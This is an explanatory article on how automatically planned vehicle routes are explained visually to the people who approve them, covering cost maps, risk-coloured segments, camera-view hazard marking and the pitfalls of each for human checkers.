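# Visual explanations of automatically planned routes: showing risks, hazards and alternatives to the people who check them

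## Automatic route planners and the people who check them

A route planner is software that chooses a path for a vehicle, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car, a cargo ship or an unmanned army truck. Often a person has to approve the route before the vehicle sets off, or watch the vehicle follow it, and may have little idea how the software chose it. Visual explanations are displays meant to help that person understand the choice, such as maps that colour the risky stretches, camera pictures with hazards marked on them, and drawings of the routes that the planner rejected. Designers hope that these displays will help people catch bad routes, but they may also just lead people to agree with the planner more often.

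Suppose an operator at a delivery company has thirty seconds to approve or reject a drone flight. The screen shows a map with a dashed line from a depot to a clinic across town. The line runs straight for a kilometre, bends well to the north, crosses a rail yard and comes back. The route could be fine, but the operator can't tell from the map why it bends. The bend might keep the drone away from a crowded market, or it might only avoid a patch of ground for which the planner has no data. The map also doesn't show whether a crane went up in the rail yard on Tuesday.

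### How a planner arrives at a route

Many planners work from a cost map, a grid in which each cell holds a penalty for crossing it. *Environmental Representation*, part of the manual for the open-source robot navigation package Nav2, describes cells as free, occupied, unknown or "inflated", which means close enough to an obstacle to carry an extra penalty. EasyNav, a similar package, marks free space as 0, ground that is harder to cross or nearer to an obstacle as 1 to 252, cells right beside an obstacle as 253, blocked cells as 254 and unknown cells as 255.

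Designers of route planners decide how to treat ground the sensors haven't seen. The small pest-control drone in *An Efficient Ground-aerial Transportation System for Pest Control* (2025) plans on a grid four metres square, with cells 10 cm wide, the width of the drone. Its designers gave obstacles an infinite penalty, so that no route can cross them, and gave cells outside the depth sensor's view a higher penalty than free ones, since they could contain obstacles. Other planners treat unseen ground as clear until a sensor shows otherwise, and a route drawn across that ground looks the same under either rule.

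Given the grid, a start and a goal, the planner searches for the chain of cells with the lowest total weight. A common method, A* (pronounced "A-star"), works outward from the start. For each cell it reaches, it adds the weight of the path so far to an estimate of the weight remaining, then continues from the cell with the lowest sum. As long as the estimate is never too high, this finds the route with the lowest total weight on the grid.

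The formula that ROS, the Robot Operating System project, documents for EasyNav's planner shows how distance and danger trade off:

$$\text{new total} = \text{total so far} + \text{step cost} \times \left(1 + \text{cost factor} \times \frac{\text{cell cost}}{254}\right)$$

Suppose a planner can choose between a direct route of ten steps, four of them through cells with a cost value of 200, and a detour of eighteen steps through free cells. Each step adds 1 to a route's total. With a cost factor of 1, the direct route totals about 13 and the detour 18, so the planner takes the direct route. With a factor of 5, the direct route totals about 26, so the planner takes the detour. The terrain, map and goal are the same in both cases. The route changes because of one number in a settings file, and an operator looking at the drawn route cannot see that.

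The penalty for crossing a cell usually combines several factors. *A Route Network Planning Method for Urban Air Delivery* (2022) adds up a delivery drone's energy use, the risk to people on the ground and the use of airspace. It gives most areas a risk weight of 1, crowded areas and critical infrastructure a higher weight, and empty land a lower one. *MOAR Planner* (2026) balances safety, time and energy for an inspection drone. The weights can change with the phase of the mission, so that the drone flies more cautiously in an evacuation than on an ordinary exit.

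This bundling is a large part of the appeal. *Multi-Scale Cell Decomposition for Path Planning using Restrictive Routing Potential Fields* (2024) lists noise, privacy, obstacle clearance and ground risk among the things that matter for city flights, and counts it as a benefit that a single cost map can integrate several risk factors. This helps the search, but the person checking the result loses information, because a cell with a cost of 180 could be a school or a power line, and turning such costs into a statement about risk takes further calculation. The route is also least-cost only on this map, so if nobody has entered a crane, A* can work correctly and still return a route through it.

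Some learned planners have no explicit cost map. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) studies a self-driving system in which a trained neural network scores candidate paths. The system ranks the paths but has no grid of costs that a person could inspect.

Even a professional can misread such a system. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, an account of the same research on its publication in *Nature* in September 2026, describes a test car that kept stopping for a cyclist on a private track. The safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist. In fact, the planner had picked a path that would have ended in a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking activated. The driver learned this from an added module, CW-Net, which translates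 the planner's internal processing into concepts such as "close to cyclist".

### Who does the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule that would let people who are not pilots in the traditional sense approve routes for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* explains that the proposal moves away from licensing individual pilots and towards recurrent training for set roles, including operations supervisor and flight coordinator. The agency sent its final text for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

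Driverless cars have remote staff who can assist or drive them. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) includes these remote operators among the people who should receive explanations. Military projects put one person in charge of several vehicles. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a prototype for supervising a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, a job roughly like overseeing a convoy of driverless trucks. At sea, a ship's officer may check a route that voyage-planning software has proposed.

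Here, a "non-expert" operator is someone who has not been taught how route planners work. An officer with twenty years at sea can be a non-expert in this sense while knowing far more about weather than the people who wrote the software. Such an officer doesn't know which factors the planner takes into account, how its weights balance a longer trip against a safer one, how old its data are, or how it handles a cell that has no data.

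Showing people the raw cost map would not fix this. In their survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) do not expect laypeople to quickly understand even models that engineers consider interpretable. Lay users need explanations that assume less background knowledge than the technical detail developers want. Training can provide some of that knowledge. In a 2017 experiment by Payre and colleagues, reviewed by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, drivers trained in automated driving took over faster in emergencies than untrained drivers, and their trust better matched the system's abilities.

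### What the operator sees, and when

The delivery operator has a map view, which shows the terrain from above with the route drawn over it. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, possible paths appear as dashed lines and turn solid once the operator confirms the plan. A map view covers the whole trip, including parts the vehicle will not reach for an hour, but usually much of what it shows comes from stored data. A scene view shows the picture from a camera on the vehicle, with marks laid over it. It covers only the next stretch, but the operator can check the marks against the picture and spot a pedestrian who has no box around them. If a crane is missing from a map, the operator can't tell from the map alone.

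The two can overlap. The dashboard map in the study by Kenny and colleagues shows what the car has detected along with its planned path.

Checking a route before departure is a different job from supervising the vehicle on the way. Before departure, the vehicle waits for the operator's approval, but once it is moving, it follows the plan unless the operator intervenes. The supervisor also has less time to decide and may have other vehicles to watch. If the planner can change the route during the trip, the vehicle may not follow the one the operator approved. EasyNav's planner, according to the ROS documentation, has a continuous replanning setting, on by default, that computes a new route whenever the map or the goal changes.

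### Four outcomes of a check

A check can end in four ways:

| | The route is good | The route is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator approves** | Correct acceptance | Incorrect acceptance |
| **The operator rejects** | Incorrect rejection | Correct rejection |

"Wrong" here means wrong in the world. A route through the crane is wrong however cheap it is on the cost map.

Chen and colleagues describe nearly the same scheme in terms of signal detection theory, the standard account of how people tell signals from noise. They add a case missing from the table, in which an operator rejects a wrong plan but replaces it with another wrong one. For example, the delivery operator might correctly reject the rail-yard route, then drag the line over the crowded market. Experimenters who count only button presses will miss this second error.

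The four outcomes have to stay apart because the overall share of correct decisions can mislead. Say that five routes in a hundred are wrong. An operator who approves all hundred is right 95 times and has caught nothing. (Researchers separate how well a person tells good plans from bad, called sensitivity, from how readily the person agrees whatever the plan's quality, called bias.)

Incorrect acceptance worries designers most, and one of its causes is overtrust, which means relying on a planner more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the related tendency to favour an automated suggestion and ignore evidence against it, even when that evidence is right. A single incorrect acceptance is not proof of either. If nothing on the screen or outside the window could have revealed the crane, the operator made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Automation bias is a much more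 likely explanation if the operator had contrary evidence in front of them, such as a notice from the rail yard on the desk.

Drawing on earlier research on automation, Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of error that overtrust produces. In an error of commission, the person follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. In an error of omission, the person fails to notice a problem because no alert went off. Approving a bad route before departure is typically an error of commission, while letting a bad route continue during the trip is typically an error of omission. A display that reduces one kind of error may therefore do little to reduce the other.

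The opposite failure is distrust, which leads operators to reject good routes. Although this looks safer, a grounded drone delivers nothing to the clinic, and an operator who keeps overriding good routes has to come up with alternatives under time pressure.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues use their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to sort the information the screen could show in those thirty seconds. The model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next.

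Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. The dashed line to the clinic belongs here. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the plan and the constraints that shaped it. In one army project, the designers put icons over a satellite view of the possible routes. The icons marked hazards (such as rough ground that could overheat the robot), advantages (such as a clear line of sight) and information the robot still needed. Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain that forecast is. A display might draw a wide margin around a path to show that the vehicle may stray from it, or flag a weather report as out of date.

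Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may not need all three levels, only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). That would suit the delivery case, since every added item takes time to read, but leaving out level 2 could hide an error. A forecast of 98% success, computed from a cost map without the crane, is wrong for the same reason the route is wrong. Level 2 might have let the operator notice that the data on the rail yard were a month old.

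The model is meant to calibrate trust, so more transparency should sometimes reduce it. If the display shows that a planner is unreliable, a person who understands the display ought to rely on the planner less. Helldin and colleagues found something similar in a 2013 driving study, reviewed by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, in which participants who received information about the car's uncertainty trusted the car less than those who did not. The SAT model is a way of sorting information, not evidence that a given display works. The researchers who proposed it called for experiments comparing designs and for measurements of the extra workload.

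### Is planning the neglected part?

Driving software has several stages: perception (detecting what is around the car), localisation (working out where the car is), planning, and control (steering and speed). Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on explaining such systems, from a search covering 2018 to 2023. They concluded that research had concentrated on perception and control and lacked in-depth studies of planning and localisation. They also found that much of the work on planning produced explanations that ordinary users would not easily follow.

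A second review from the same year, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), found instead that control was the neglected stage, consistently behind both perception and planning. The rankings probably differ because the two reviews classify explanations differently. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues count explanations of actions such as stopping or changing lane under control, though they note that these are closely tied to perception and planning. Someone else could classify "the car stopped because of a cyclist" under planning and get the other ranking.

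In any case, the claim that planning is neglected looks weaker now, at least for cars. Besides the *Nature* paper on CW-Net, *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) examines whether measures of what influenced a planner's output can warn of its mistakes, and *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) covers building explanation into a driving planner from the start.

Both reviews report a shortage of work aimed at the people who use these explanations, so that claim is better supported. Only 67 of the 135 papers that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues examined specified whom the explanation was for, and Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a disconnect between research on what end users need and research on explaining the driving software. The 2026 papers also deal with how a car should move over the next few seconds. That is a separate task from choosing a whole route on a map, which the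 delivery operator has to approve.

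## What a coloured route segment says about risk

Many displays divide a route into short segments and colour each one by its risk value. On the delivery operator's screen, the route to the clinic might be green over the houses and red over the rail yard. Red can stand for several different quantities, and whether the operator should reject the route depends on which one the designers chose.

### Hazard, risk, cost and uncertainty

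A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as the crane in the rail yard. Risk combines the chance of harm with how bad the harm would be. A crane over an empty siding and a crane over a playground are the same kind of hazard, but the risk is higher at the playground because a drone that hits the crane could fall on children. The planner's cost often includes both risk and harmless factors, such as distance. Uncertainty is how far off any of these values could be because the data are old, sparse or missing.

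*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for autonomous ships that scores each stretch of a route by adding its length, its risk and a penalty for changing course. The penalty stops the route from zigzagging between patches of low risk. On a map coloured by this score, a sharp turn in open water would look worse than a straight run, even where neither endangers the ship.

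Colours are a less direct measure of danger when they show the total cost of getting from each spot to the goal. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, tested such a map for astronauts walking on the Moon. Easy ground far from the goal can get a high-cost colour and a bad patch right beside the goal can get a low-cost one, so someone who took the colours to show danger would misread both.

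Two risk displays can give the same colour conflicting meanings. In *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues compared two NASA prototypes for checking drone flights before take-off, HATIS and the Consolidated Dashboard. A yellow route in HATIS was "acceptable", but a yellow alert in the Dashboard meant that the flight had exceeded a limit and needed a new plan. On the Dashboard's map, yellow could also mean a low population density or an "ok" satellite signal.

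### Where a segment's value comes from

Some designers build the values by hand, drawing a layer around each known threat that fades with distance. Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, describe planning software of that name for unmanned army ground vehicles, whose main danger is detection by the enemy. In ARGUS, detection is certain close to a sensor and impossible beyond the sensor's range. In the fading zone between those two distances, the chance of detection is

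$$(1 - x^2)^p$$

Here $x$ is how far through the fading zone the vehicle is, from 0 at the inner edge to 1 at the outer edge, and $p$ sets how steeply the chance falls. If a sensor has a range of 1,000 metres and is certain to detect a vehicle within 200 metres, a vehicle 600 metres away is halfway through the fading zone. With $p = 2$, its chance of detection is $(1 - 0.5^2)^2$, or about 56%.

An army may not know exactly where a sensor is, so ARGUS accepts a probability for each possible position and averages the curve over them. A hill that certainly has a sensor on it gets a detection chance of 1. If the sensor could equally well be on any of ten hills that are far apart, each hill gets 0.1. The map then shows one strong threat in an unknown place as ten pale patches, which look like ten weak threats.

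ARGUS combines several threats by multiplying the chances of escaping each one. It then multiplies the chance of detection by a number representing how serious detection would be. For a group of vehicles, each cell is given the highest risk found anywhere within the group's width, so a red cell on the line may reflect danger well to one side of it.

Gezer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian network, a probability model made up of a diagram of causes and effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The inputs include the water's depth, the distance to shore, and how close another ship will pass and when. For both collision and grounding, the network gives the probability of each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The planner assigns the levels weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, averages them using the probabilities, and divides by 256 to get a score between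 0 and 1.

Suppose the network gives grounding at some point a 6% chance of marginal damage, a 3% chance of moderate damage and a 1% chance of catastrophe. The score is

$$\frac{0.06 \times 4 + 0.03 \times 16 + 0.01 \times 256}{256} \approx 0.013$$

Catastrophe is the least likely kind of harm here but contributes almost four-fifths of the score, because one catastrophe is weighted as heavily as four critical accidents. Gezer and colleagues themselves set the strength of the network's links and did not calibrate it to accident data, so they use the network's values to compare places and not to predict accidents. A score of 0.013 therefore doesn't mean 13 groundings in a thousand passages.

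The score also depends on the ship's heading and time of arrival, because other ships move. The same patch of water may be red for a ship that arrives at ten o'clock and green for one that arrives five minutes later, so the map can't be used as a general chart of dangerous places.

Developers can also get values from simulation, by running the planner many times and recording where things go wrong. Gros, Groß and colleagues did this in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*. They trained a neural network to drive in Racetrack, a standard test problem in which a car has to cross a grid without crashing, which they extended with traffic. Their display marks places on the map with four rings. The innermost stands for crashes, and the outer three for moments when the car would hit another vehicle in one, two or three steps if neither changed its velocity.

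The colour of each ring shows the number of such events, not the share of runs that went wrong. Suppose 12 of 1,000 passing cars crash at a junction and 3 of 20 crash on a side street. The junction looks four times as bad by number, but the share of cars that crash is far higher on the side street, at 15% against 1.2%. An operator whose route uses the side street needs that share, along with the number of runs it is based on.

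Gros and colleagues tested their display on 68 students. Half had the full tool, and half saw only the cars' paths with a few basic marks. When the students classified situations that the researchers had picked, the tool group did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When they had to find examples of each type of situation themselves, the tool group gave about 15% more correct answers, a significant difference, and explained them better. The tool also showed speeds and highlighted dangerous moments, so the study doesn't show that the rings alone caused the improvement. An operator's job of approving a given route is closer to the classification task, where the evidence of a benefit is weaker.

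### From segments to a whole route

If each segment has a real probability of harm, the total risk of the route is one minus the chance of getting through every segment safely:

$$\text{total risk} = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance of a crash on the first segment, $p_2$ the chance on the second for a vehicle that reaches it, and so on. Scores like the ship planner's are not probabilities, so they don't belong in this formula. The formula also leaves out severity, so the invented example below assumes that a crash would be equally bad everywhere. In the example, the display turns a segment red when the chance of a crash on it reaches 1%.

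| | Risk of each segment | Total risk | Red segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | Ten at 0.2% | 1.98% | None |
| **Route B** | Nine at 0.05%, one at 1.2% | 1.64% | One |

An operator who avoids red will choose Route A, although it is about a fifth more dangerous. Route A's risk is spread so thinly that no segment reaches the threshold for red.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If red begins at 0.15%, all of Route A turns red while Route B still has one red segment, so Route B correctly looks safer. But if Route A's segments were at 0.16% each, its total would be 1.59%, making it the safer route, and it would still be entirely red. With a threshold, the colours show whether each segment's risk is above or below it, but not by how much. A continuous colour scale keeps more of that information, though few people could work out a route's total risk from ten shades of orange.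 The simplest remedy is to print the total beside each route.

The red segment is still useful because it shows where a change would help most. If the delivery operator waits until the crane on Route B has stopped work, and this cuts that segment's risk to 0.05%, the total falls to about 0.5%. Route A has no single segment where a change would lower the total as much.

Operators can make a route riskier if they treat removing the red as the goal. HATIS lets users drag a route and see the alerts update. Feldman and colleagues report that participants liked this but were often guessing, moving the line until the alerts cleared. Someone who did this with Route B could end up on Route A, which has no red segments but a higher risk.

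The same thing can happen inside a planner, where a limit on the risk in each cell may do little to protect the vehicle over the whole trip. Soares and Grilo used ARGUS to plan routes across a military training area in Portugal. With a limit of 0.5 on the risk in any one cell, the fastest route took 24 minutes and had a 0.04% chance of survival. When they instead minimised total risk with a 30-minute time limit, the chance of survival rose to 2.29%, and with a 40-minute limit it reached 12.06%.

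Gezer and colleagues' planner adds up risk along the route and also rejects any stretch where a sampled point scores above 0.15, to keep a low average from hiding a short dangerous stretch. It samples at most three points on each stretch, so it may miss the true peak between them.

How designers divide a route into segments can change its colours without changing the danger. If they split Route B's red segment into six equal pieces with the risk spread evenly, each piece has a risk of about 0.2% and none is red. If they draw Route A as one long segment, all of it turns red. Colouring by risk per kilometre avoids this, because dividing a stretch with evenly spread risk doesn't change its rate.

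Cell size can also distort the total. ARGUS calculates a risk for each position, whatever the cell size, then multiplies the chances of survival across all the cells on the route. Halving the cell width would roughly double the number of cells the route crosses, so by the published formula a 36% chance of survival would fall to about 13%, even though the vehicle and the threats were the same.

Designers also have to choose how to combine several readings from one segment into a single colour. In *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision*, Valls, Tyrakowski and colleagues (2026) have an AI model answer questions about street photographs, such as whether there are stairs or roadworks. Each photograph gets a risk score, and the system combines the scores along a street segment to place it in one of four bands, from "Safe" to "High Risk". Showing only the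 worst score would keep a single dangerous crossing visible, but it would also tend to make longer segments look worse, because more photographs mean more chances of a bad score.

An average does not show how risk adds up over a longer route. HATIS reports the average and maximum chance of a casualty along a flight, but neither is the total. A route twice as long as Route A, with the same 0.2% risk on every segment, has the same average and maximum but a higher total risk of 3.9%.

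**Risks that segments share.** Multiplying the values on the map also assumes that each one still holds after the vehicle gets through the earlier segments. Suppose Route A's 0.2% comes entirely from the chance that the wind is so much stronger than forecast that it would bring the drone down anywhere on the route. If the drone survives the first segment, the wind is not that strong, so the remaining segments add no risk. The total is then 0.2%, not 1.98%, and Route A is much safer than Route B. *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (2019) allows for this by defining a path's risk as the probability that the robot fails to finish it, with the risk at each point depending on what came before.

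Some risks depend on the whole path and can't be assigned to any one place on it. *Explicit-risk-aware Path Planning with Reward Maximization* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2019) compares two ways for a small drone to get through a narrow, twisting corridor. One path stays as far as possible from the walls but needs six turns. The other is nearly straight but passes close to obstacles. Adding up the risk at each point favours the path with six turns, because the sum leaves out the danger of turning so often. The paper's planner therefore calculates a separate risk for the whole path, based on features such as its length and number of turns. A map that colours only places can't show this risk, so it has to appear beside the map.

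### What ARGUS and NASA's tools show

ARGUS gives the commander a heat map, in which colour changes smoothly with risk, and a separate land-cover map, which helps explain where the vehicle will be slow. A banner shows the route's length, expected time and chance of survival. Other panels show the altitude along the route, the types of terrain, the distance travelled in high-risk zones and the closest approach to each known threat.

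The chance of survival covers the whole trip. The distance in high-risk zones depends on a threshold, so it has the same weakness as red segments and shows no exposure at all for Route A. The closest approach to each threat is easy to check against outside knowledge. An officer who knows of a sensor missing from the list has found a fault in the plan's data, which a smooth heat map would probably not have revealed. But 400 metres from a sensor may be safe or fatal depending on the sensor's range, so the table needs that range too.

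A commander should not read the reported chances of survival as forecasts. For the safest route, Soares and Grilo report a 36% chance of survival and an accumulated risk of 20.28 on the planner's logarithmic scale. By their formula, that risk gives a chance of survival of about two in a billion. The reported percentages fit only if the accumulated risk is first divided by about 20, a step that is not in the published formula. The percentages may still rank routes correctly. In a Portuguese Army exercise, the team showed that a vehicle's control software could load an ARGUS route, but they did not test whether commanders understood the maps.

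NASA's two tools cover battery charge, GPS quality, radio interference, distance to buildings and trees, and danger to people on the ground. The Consolidated Dashboard lists every drone in a table, with one coloured alert for each type of hazard. Clicking an alert shows the problem on the map, which can include a heat map for danger to people. HATIS covers one drone at a time. It rates the route "good", "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the route line changes colour at the point where, for example, the battery falls too low.

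Sixteen people, half of them human-factors specialists and half people with drone experience, used both the Dashboard and HATIS. On simple questions about what was on the screen, they averaged 91% correct with the Dashboard and 93% with HATIS. But HATIS worked better for finding where on a route a building or tree was too close, while the Dashboard worked better for seeing which drones endangered people. In one scenario, everyone using the Dashboard could name a particular drone's alerts, but only half of those using HATIS could.

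Several errors came from the display, not the risk calculation. Clicking an alert on the Dashboard changed it from red or yellow to blue, so participants who had to count alerts missed some. On HATIS, hazard icons could cover one another. The battery limit was 15% on HATIS and 25% on the Dashboard, so a flight whose battery was predicted to fall to 20% would pass on HATIS but raise an alert on the Dashboard. An operator who moves between such tools needs to see the limit next to the colour.

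### Ground with no data

If a map colours only the areas its makers have data on, readers can easily mistake the blank areas for safe ones. The same can happen when a data source fails. HATIS lost its GPS-quality service halfway through the NASA study, and participants worried that missing GPS information could give operators a false sense of security.

Missing data also distorts totals. Suppose there is no data for one of Route A's ten segments. If the software skips that segment, the total drops from 1.98% to 1.79%, and the route appears safer even though its actual risk hasn't changed. A range would show the uncertainty. If the missing segment's risk could be anywhere from zero to 3%, the total lies between 1.79% and 4.73%, and the operator can see that this segment could add more risk than the other nine combined.

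One option is to show poorly observed ground as risky. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a system that builds a risk map from camera images and assigns less confidence to things further from the camera. The edges of its map therefore show a higher risk, while ground the camera has seen well counts as safe. This is cautious, but it gives one colour two meanings, and an operator might respond to each differently, sending a vehicle for a second look at ground the camera barely saw but steering it around a known hazard. The rule also doesn't cover all unseen ground, because the map has empty patches where granite blocks hid the ground from the camera.

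A display is clearer if it keeps colour for the estimated risk and uses a pattern for missing data. Grey hatching, for example, looks different from both the green of a safe segment and the blank background. The hatching should cover the route line as well as the ground around it, and the legend should say "no data". If data are old, the display can show their date. Participants in NASA's study asked to know how recent the information was. Fading the colour to show doubt would mislead people, because a faded red looks like a lower risk. Hatching can't mark a crane that nobody has entered, though, because the software doesn't detect that anything is missing.

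Maps based on simulation can also make an untested place look safe. In the Racetrack display, a place that no simulated car reached has no rings, and neither does a place that a thousand cars crossed without trouble. A small number of safe runs can mislead too, because even if the true chance of a crash is 10% per run, 20 runs will all pass safely 12% of the time. Printing the number of runs would let an operator tell a well-tested segment from an untested one.

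Uncertainty inside a model is harder to draw. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not express their uncertainty about its structure and probability tables. Users can inspect separate maps for grounding and collision, with bar charts at chosen points. A ship's officer could use these to see that a patch is red because of shallow water, and then check the nautical chart. But the officer could not tell from the colours whether the designers had overestimated the effect of depth.

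### How people read such maps

In experiments on risk and cost maps, people have mostly had to find information or plan their own routes, which is only part of checking someone else's route. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that redraws official hazard maps, choosing which details to keep and how to colour and label them, without changing the hazard zones. The study used maps of floods, landslides and storm surges in two Japanese cities.

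Twenty-four people with little or no experience of hazard mapping used an official map of one district and an AI-made map of another. They located shelters, compared the severity of risks and planned an evacuation route. Their average accuracy was 0.75 out of 1 with the AI-made maps, compared with 0.66 with the official ones, and their average time was 19.9 minutes, compared with 26.5. They also found the AI-made maps less demanding, and 20 of the 24 preferred them.

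So design can help untrained readers a good deal, even when the underlying data stay the same. The new maps also had fewer details, clearer labels and simpler legends, so the study doesn't show that better colours were responsible. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the maps, and neither did their ratings of how well each map helped them understand how severe the hazards were. The gain may have come mainly from finding things faster. Some participants worried that the simpler maps might leave out something important, which is a reasonable worry for an operator who has to catch a wrong route.

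The cartographers whom Wu and colleagues interviewed beforehand complained that when a map uses several hues for one type of hazard, readers struggle to tell which level is worse. The same problem applies to coloured routes, where a single hue running from light to dark would give the levels an obvious order.

Marquez and Cummings studied a task closer to route planning. Their 27 participants, mostly graduate students, had to find the path between two points on the Moon that passed through a set area and had the lowest total penalty, which depended on the angle of the sunlight. One group had a map with height contours, another had colours showing the total penalty to the goal, and a third had both. Each person first placed every point of the path by hand, and the software calculated the penalty. They then repeated the task with software that drew the lowest-penalty path through a single point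 of their choice.

The type of map made no significant overall difference to the cost of people's paths, the time they took or their awareness of the situation. Some participants said they hadn't known exactly how to use the cost colours. Each group had only nine people and the cost formulas were fairly simple, so the result doesn't prove that the colours were useless.

On the harder cost formula, people's paths had an average cost 15.5% higher than the best possible path when they planned by hand, and 0.25% higher with the automatic planner. They also finished sooner with the planner, in 162 seconds on average instead of 242. But they understood less of what was on the screen, even though the cost colours were displayed. Out of four questions about the map and the costs, they answered an average of 3.2 correctly after planning by hand and 2.3 after using the planner. Everyone used the planner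 second, so tiredness may explain part of the drop, but Marquez and Cummings also found that people spent less time adjusting their paths when the software drew them.

Cummings, Marquez and Roy's *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support* followed up with harder problems. The 34 participants worked with four cost formulas of increasing complexity, including one that combined an astronaut's energy use with the lighting. They also had to plan when the automation was not working properly. The researchers again found no main effect of the type of map, which suggests that the colours had not failed earlier only because the problems were too easy.

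## Marking hazards in the camera view

A camera on the vehicle can pick up an oncoming cyclist or a crane that is missing from the map, and software can mark what it detects on the picture. Some designers instead rebuild the street as a 3D scene. A rebuilt scene is tidier, but it contains only what the software has detected, so a pedestrian the software missed doesn't appear in it.

### What software can draw

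The most basic mark is an outline or a patch of colour over each detected object. Software often colours the picture using semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, compared example pictures from 50 research papers and found no common colour scheme. An operator who changes systems may therefore have to learn new colours.

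The camera view can also show the predicted paths of other road users. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) uses software that predicts six possible paths for each nearby vehicle over the next three seconds. The display shows only the most likely path, to avoid clutter. Each line runs from blue near the vehicle to red at the far end, where the prediction is least certain. On a standard dataset of recorded traffic, the most likely path ended 4.19 metres from the vehicle's actual position, about the length of a car. The five hidden paths therefore matter, especially at a junction, where the second most likely path may be a turn across the road.

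The vehicle's intended path usually appears as a line or ribbon on the road ahead. If it crosses another road user's predicted path, the display can mark where the two may meet. The crossing is dangerous only if both arrive at about the same time. Suppose a car is 24 metres from the crossing point at 8 metres per second, and a cyclist is 15 metres from it at 5 metres per second. Both arrive in three seconds, so the display should mark the spot. If the cyclist slows to 3 metres per second, the car arrives two seconds earlier and the mark may disappear, although the paths still cross. A small error in the predicted speed can therefore add or remove a warning.

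### Did the hazard change the plan?

An outline around a cyclist shows only that the software has detected the cyclist, but a viewer can easily assume that the car is also allowing for them. The safety driver on the private track made this mistake about a test car that was stopping only through emergency braking. An outline around the cyclist would have made the driver's wrong explanation even more convincing.

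The removal test checks whether a hazard that the software detected also changed the plan. The software deletes the hazard from the planner's data, plans again with everything else unchanged, and compares the two plans.

Take a car on a narrow street. A parked van blocks its lane, a cyclist is approaching in the other lane, and a pedestrian is walking along the pavement. All three have outlines on the screen. The car can stay in its lane, pull around the van at once, or wait for the cyclist to go by and then pull around. With invented costs, the test gives these results:

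| Scene given to the planner | Stay in lane | Pass at once | Wait, then pass | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything present** | Blocked | 54 | 34 | Wait, then pass |
| **Without the pedestrian** | Blocked | 54 | 34 | Wait, then pass |
| **Without the cyclist** | Blocked | 24 | 34 | Pass at once |
| **Without the van** | 20 | 54 | 34 | Stay in lane |

The car leaves its lane because of the van and waits because of the cyclist, but the pedestrian does not change its plan. A display could give the van and the cyclist a heavy outline and the pedestrian a thin one.

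The comparison has to include timing. The car follows the same curve around the van whether or not it waits for the cyclist, so software that compared only the paths would not detect the cyclist's effect.

An operator looking for mistakes may learn the most from a hazard that should have changed the plan but didn't. If the car's path crosses the cyclist's, and deleting the cyclist doesn't change the plan, the planner is probably ignoring the cyclist. On the private track, such a result could have warned the safety driver before the next emergency stop.

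### The removal test in robot navigation

*Understanding Path Planning Explanations* (Halilovic and Krivic, 2023) sets out a way for robots to explain their choices to the people around them with pictures and text, and proposes a user study. *Explainable Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, 2025) reports that people in a later study mostly preferred pictures and text together. But people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them catch more errors.

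A more recent version uses a close relative of the removal test. Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, describe a robot librarian whose way to a bookshelf may be blocked. Instead of deleting objects, the software considers changes that somebody could actually make, such as moving a chair, opening a door or asking a person to step aside. It plans again after each imagined change and gives the change a score:

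$$\text{score} = \text{cost of the original route} - \text{cost of the new route}$$

A change that does not improve the route scores zero, and one that opens a route where there was none gets a large fixed bonus. In one example, a chair and a closed cabinet both stand in front of the robot, and a cart stands in a side corridor. Opening the cabinet would create a route, so the robot asks someone to do that. A rule that picked the nearest object might have chosen the chair.

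By the same formula, the van on the narrow street scores 14, because removing it cuts the cost from 34 to 20. The cyclist scores 10 and the pedestrian zero. Removing both the van and the cyclist cuts the cost by 14, not 24, because the cyclist is no longer in the way once the van has gone. A display therefore shouldn't present such scores as shares of one total.

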